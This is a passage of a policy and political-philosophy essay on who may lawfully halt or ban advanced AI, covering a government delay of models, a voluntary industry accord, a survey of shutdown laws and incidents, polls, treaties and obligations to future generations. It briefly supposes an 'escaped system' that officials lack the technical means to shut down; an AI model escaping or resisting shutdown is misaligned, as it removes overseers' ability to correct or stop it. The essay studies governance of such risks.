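The order's section on powerful models also states that nothing in it authorises compulsory licensing. The June letter didn't technically break this rule, because Commerce relied on export law instead. The distinction may have seemed minor to a company deciding whether it could release a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that a voluntary scheme has a weakness too, because it leaves gaps if a major developer declines to join.

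Voluntary requests are also harder to refuse in practice than in principle. In June, OpenAI agreed under protest to delay its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* describes how one-off decisions can come to work like a rule that nobody formally adopted. By August the government had a rulebook for the most advanced models but kept it private, and smaller laboratories were unhappy about the secrecy (Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Voters can't judge rules they aren't allowed to read, so keeping them secret weakens the basis of the executive's authority.

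On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company is to set up controls on its models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent directors to oversee the rest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Perez adds that the Accord contains nothing about halting a system.

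Nobody needs a right to rule to propose an agreement that anyone may decline, just as the village chemist would not have needed one to ask her neighbours to boil their water. But because the agreement is voluntary, it gives nobody the right to stop a company that breaks its word or never signed. The Accord leaves open the possibility of turning its steps into law later, and a legislature that did so would at least be able to see which steps had worked.

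### Four questions about a power to stop

Perez argues that any law for stopping an AI system has to answer four questions:

1. What can people actually stop, and what damage might stopping it do?
2. Who may order the stop?
3. What evidence is enough to justify it?
4. Whose knowledge counts in deciding?

In June, only the first question had a clear answer. Anthropic could cut off access within hours. The two sides disagreed about the other three questions, and no statute settled them.

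Existing law offers little help elsewhere. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, along with international agreements. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to be able to stop it. Three of the seven (the EU's AI Act, an older Korean law and Vietnam's law on AI) apply to a system while it is running. The other four apply to a service or its use, such as an order suspending a chatbot. The only binding provision that covers the underlying general-purpose models is the European Commission's power to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. None of the American instruments surveyed gives officials the power to halt a running system. The company policies provide for delaying or withholding a model, but not for halting one already in use.

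A law granting the power would solve only part of the problem. Perez also used two AI models from rival laboratories to classify 1,213 reported incidents in which AI had done harm. In about 80 per cent of them nobody stopped the system. In 632 of those cases a stop was possible in principle but something was missing, and in 506 of the 632 it was legal authority rather than technology. That result is partly due to how he sorted the cases, because he counted harm from faked images and similar content as a legal gap, although no one can reliably screen such content in advance.

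For systems that act on their own, the proportions were reversed. Technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases, most of them involving vehicles and robots. The sample is small, and cars differ greatly from a superintelligence, but the cases suggest that legislation alone may not settle the matter. Congress could give an official clear legal authority to shut down an escaped system, and the official might still have no way to do it. The most important authority may therefore be the authority to act before there is a system to stop, when the evidence is weakest.

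### What voters have authorised

An elected legislature has the best claim to decide within its own country. It debates in public, it can hear the people it is about to restrict, and the next legislature can repeal its laws. Rozenshtein concludes from the June episode that Congress will have to set the standards and procedure if Washington is going to treat AI models as national-security assets it can switch on and off.

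Supporters of a ban also cite opinion polls. In the autumn of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition, commissioned a poll of 2,000 American adults about superhuman AI. It reported that 64 per cent thought either that nobody should develop it until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The first answer supports a conditional prohibition and the second a permanent ban, so the combined figure does not measure support for the bill that Sanders and Casar introduced.

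Wording also affects support for a pause. In spring 2023 the polling company YouGov told people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and asked whether they would support one. About 60 per cent said yes. Around the same time, Rethink Priorities, a research group, worded its question about a pause differently and found 51 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against. The sampling error in a poll of 2,000 people is only about two percentage points, so wording can easily change the result more than chance does.

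Both polls on a pause show more support than opposition. But respondents don't have to consider who will enforce the rule, what it will cost or when it will end, and their approval doesn't itself give anyone the authority to impose it. The polls are better evidence that a legislature may take up the subject than that voters have settled it.

The congressional elections of November 2026 can't settle it either. The United States has no national referendum, so voters have to choose between candidates who each hold positions on many issues. Suppose 52 per cent of voters support Democrats, and one in ten of those does so because of AI. Only about 5 per cent of voters would have chosen the party for its AI policy, and some of them might want a pause instead of a ban.

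This is true of almost every law, and it doesn't make laws illegitimate. An election authorises the winners to legislate, including on subjects that hardly came up in the campaign. An election gives weaker support to a measure that later winners can't undo, because voters who find out afterwards what they authorised must be able to change it. The present bill meets this condition, since a later Congress could repeal it. It would also need the signature of a president who wants to encourage superintelligence, or two thirds of each house to override his veto, so even a party with a majority in both houses couldn't impose it alone.

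### People in other countries

Congress answers only to Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the people whom a superintelligence, or a ban on one, would affect.

An international body could give everyone else more of a voice, but there is no world electorate to choose it. In 2006, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a standard for such bodies. It requires the continuing consent of democratic states. They argue that the consent of states alone isn't enough, because many governments don't represent their own people and weak countries often have little choice about signing. The institution itself must also avoid committing serious injustices, provide benefits that people couldn't get without it, and follow its own procedures and pursue its stated goals. It must give outsiders enough reliable information to check whether it meets these requirements,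 and be open to revising its aims when they object.

An AI inspectorate would find parts of this standard hard to meet. Reports that explained exactly how a laboratory had built a dangerous system would help other laboratories build one. The inspectorate could publish its decisions and let a smaller group see the evidence, but most of the public would then have to trust that group. China's agreement would also count for little under Buchanan and Keohane's first requirement, because China isn't a democracy, yet a ban that left it out would achieve much less. To be both legitimate and effective, an agency might therefore need the consent of democracies and of China.

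The United Nations Security Council can already bind countries without their consent. Nine of its fifteen members can impose a duty on every UN member state, unless one of the five permanent members vetoes it. In 2004 the Council ordered all states to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other private groups. Several governments without a seat complained that it was behaving like a world parliament. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Council in September 2026, but the briefing created no duties. If the Council tried to limit AI, the United States and China could each veto any version that restrained them too much.

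In May 2026 the US Treasury Secretary said that the US and China would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors (GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*), and in September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI. An agreement between them could restrain most of the leading developers, which makes it the most practical route to a worldwide limit. But they govern only about a fifth of the world's people, and the rest may want something else from AI. Consultations before an international meeting on AI governance drew over 1,500 written submissions. Governments put building up countries' ability to use AI first, whereas most other groups put safety first (Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The people who send in submissions aren't a representative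 sample, but poor countries could still see a treaty written only to prevent catastrophe as a way of keeping them poor.

Some countries would never sign a treaty banning superintelligence, and a treaty doesn't bind a state that hasn't joined it. India and Pakistan didn't break the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty when they tested bombs in 1998, because they had refused to join it. Suppose 60 countries formed a coalition and banned superintelligence, and another country began to build it. On Simmons's view of authority, the coalition could still demand that the country stop, provided the danger is real. That wouldn't entitle the coalition to inspect every university in the country for the next thirty years, or to ration its chips so that it never caught up.

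The lack of consent is also an objection to the country that carries on. If it releases a system that strangers can copy, the 60 countries that voted against the risk will bear it anyway. If its government claims a sovereign right to build the system, it has to explain why those countries' sovereignty counts for less.

### People not yet born

Future people can't join a treaty or vote in an election, so any lasting decision is made without them. Thomas Jefferson thought this limited how long any law could rightfully last. In a letter to James Madison in September 1789, he took it as self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but has no right to use it up or restrict how later generations use it. He calculated from the mortality tables of his time that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, rounded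 this up to 19 years, and concluded that every constitution and every law should then expire. Enforcing one for longer, he wrote, was "an act of force, and not of right". With today's longer lives, the same calculation would give well over 30 years.

Jefferson argued that a new generation's power to repeal laws it dislikes is not enough, because the majority cannot always get its way fairly and without obstruction. In practice, factions take over legislatures, bribery corrupts them, and repeal has to pass obstacles that the old law no longer faces. Laws can also survive through neglect, as the rule on supersonic flight did for 52 years.

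Madison replied in February 1790. He feared that if all laws expired together, people would fight over what should replace them, and that nobody would make long-term plans if property rights might vanish in a few years. He also pointed out that the dead leave benefits as well as burdens, so they may fairly leave the cost of those benefits to the people who enjoy them. A country that borrows to win its independence can reasonably expect later generations to repay part of the loan. He also thought that people who leave a law in place tacitly agree to it. Without some such idea, he argued, even majority rule would lack a basis, since each person would have to consent to it on coming of age.

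Madison's reply, that later generations consent to a law by leaving it in place, supports a ban only if they really can repeal it. Leaving a rule in place is poor evidence of agreement when three-quarters of the states must approve any change. It also matters whether the ban benefits the people it binds. People born in 2080 will have little reason to object if superintelligence would have killed everyone, since they will owe their lives to the ban. But if superintelligence would have been safe, the ban will have left them with diseases that could have been cured.

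Some constitutions now include clauses meant to protect future people, and the political philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy has examined whether they should. If lawmakers entrench a ban today for the sake of people born in 2150, they also bind people living in 2080, who will know more about AI than today's lawmakers and live closer in time to the people the ban is supposed to protect. Entrenchment makes sense if the generation in between is likely to be reckless or easily bribed, but much less sense if today's generation is simply more ignorant than that one.

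Jefferson's objection applies more strongly to an irreversible release, because a bad law can expire after 19 years and published model weights can't. If a dangerous system spreads beyond recall, later generations will have to live with it whatever they vote for. Madison might ask whether they would also inherit benefits large enough to justify the burden. Nobody can know that in advance, and if a company is wrong about it, later generations can't reverse its decision. An ordinary statute that forbids release therefore limits future people's choices less than the release does, as long as the danger is credible and the statute stays easy to repeal.

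### What each position has to accept about authority

Supporters of a permanent ban need a government to enforce it, and they can't choose which one. The officials with power to inspect data centres and decide what counts as superintelligence might be the same officials who sent a secret letter to a company they were already punishing. Supporters also have to accept that Congress represents only Americans, and that even a "permanent" ban can rightfully last only until a later legislature decides otherwise. If they want to entrench the ban so that later legislatures can't undo it, they are claiming a power to decide that they would deny to the next generation.

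If no authority may impose such a ban, a company's board will decide for everyone by default. Opponents of the ban can avoid this conclusion by arguing only that it is unnecessary, or by objecting to a particular government's record. But anyone who denies that any government could ever have the right to impose it must also deny that people may defend themselves through a government.

The position of someone who favours compulsion under strict conditions is easier in principle but harder in practice, because few of the institutions it requires exist. No American statute yet specifies who may halt an advanced AI system, on what evidence and for how long. Until one does, she has to decide whether an official who sees a real danger should act on doubtful authority or let the company carry on. She could allow him a short, reversible order like the one in June, on condition that he publish his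 reasons and defend them in court within days. She would then have to accept that some of these orders will be mistaken, and that while a mistaken order can be reversed, there is no comparable remedy if he waits and the danger turns out to be real.
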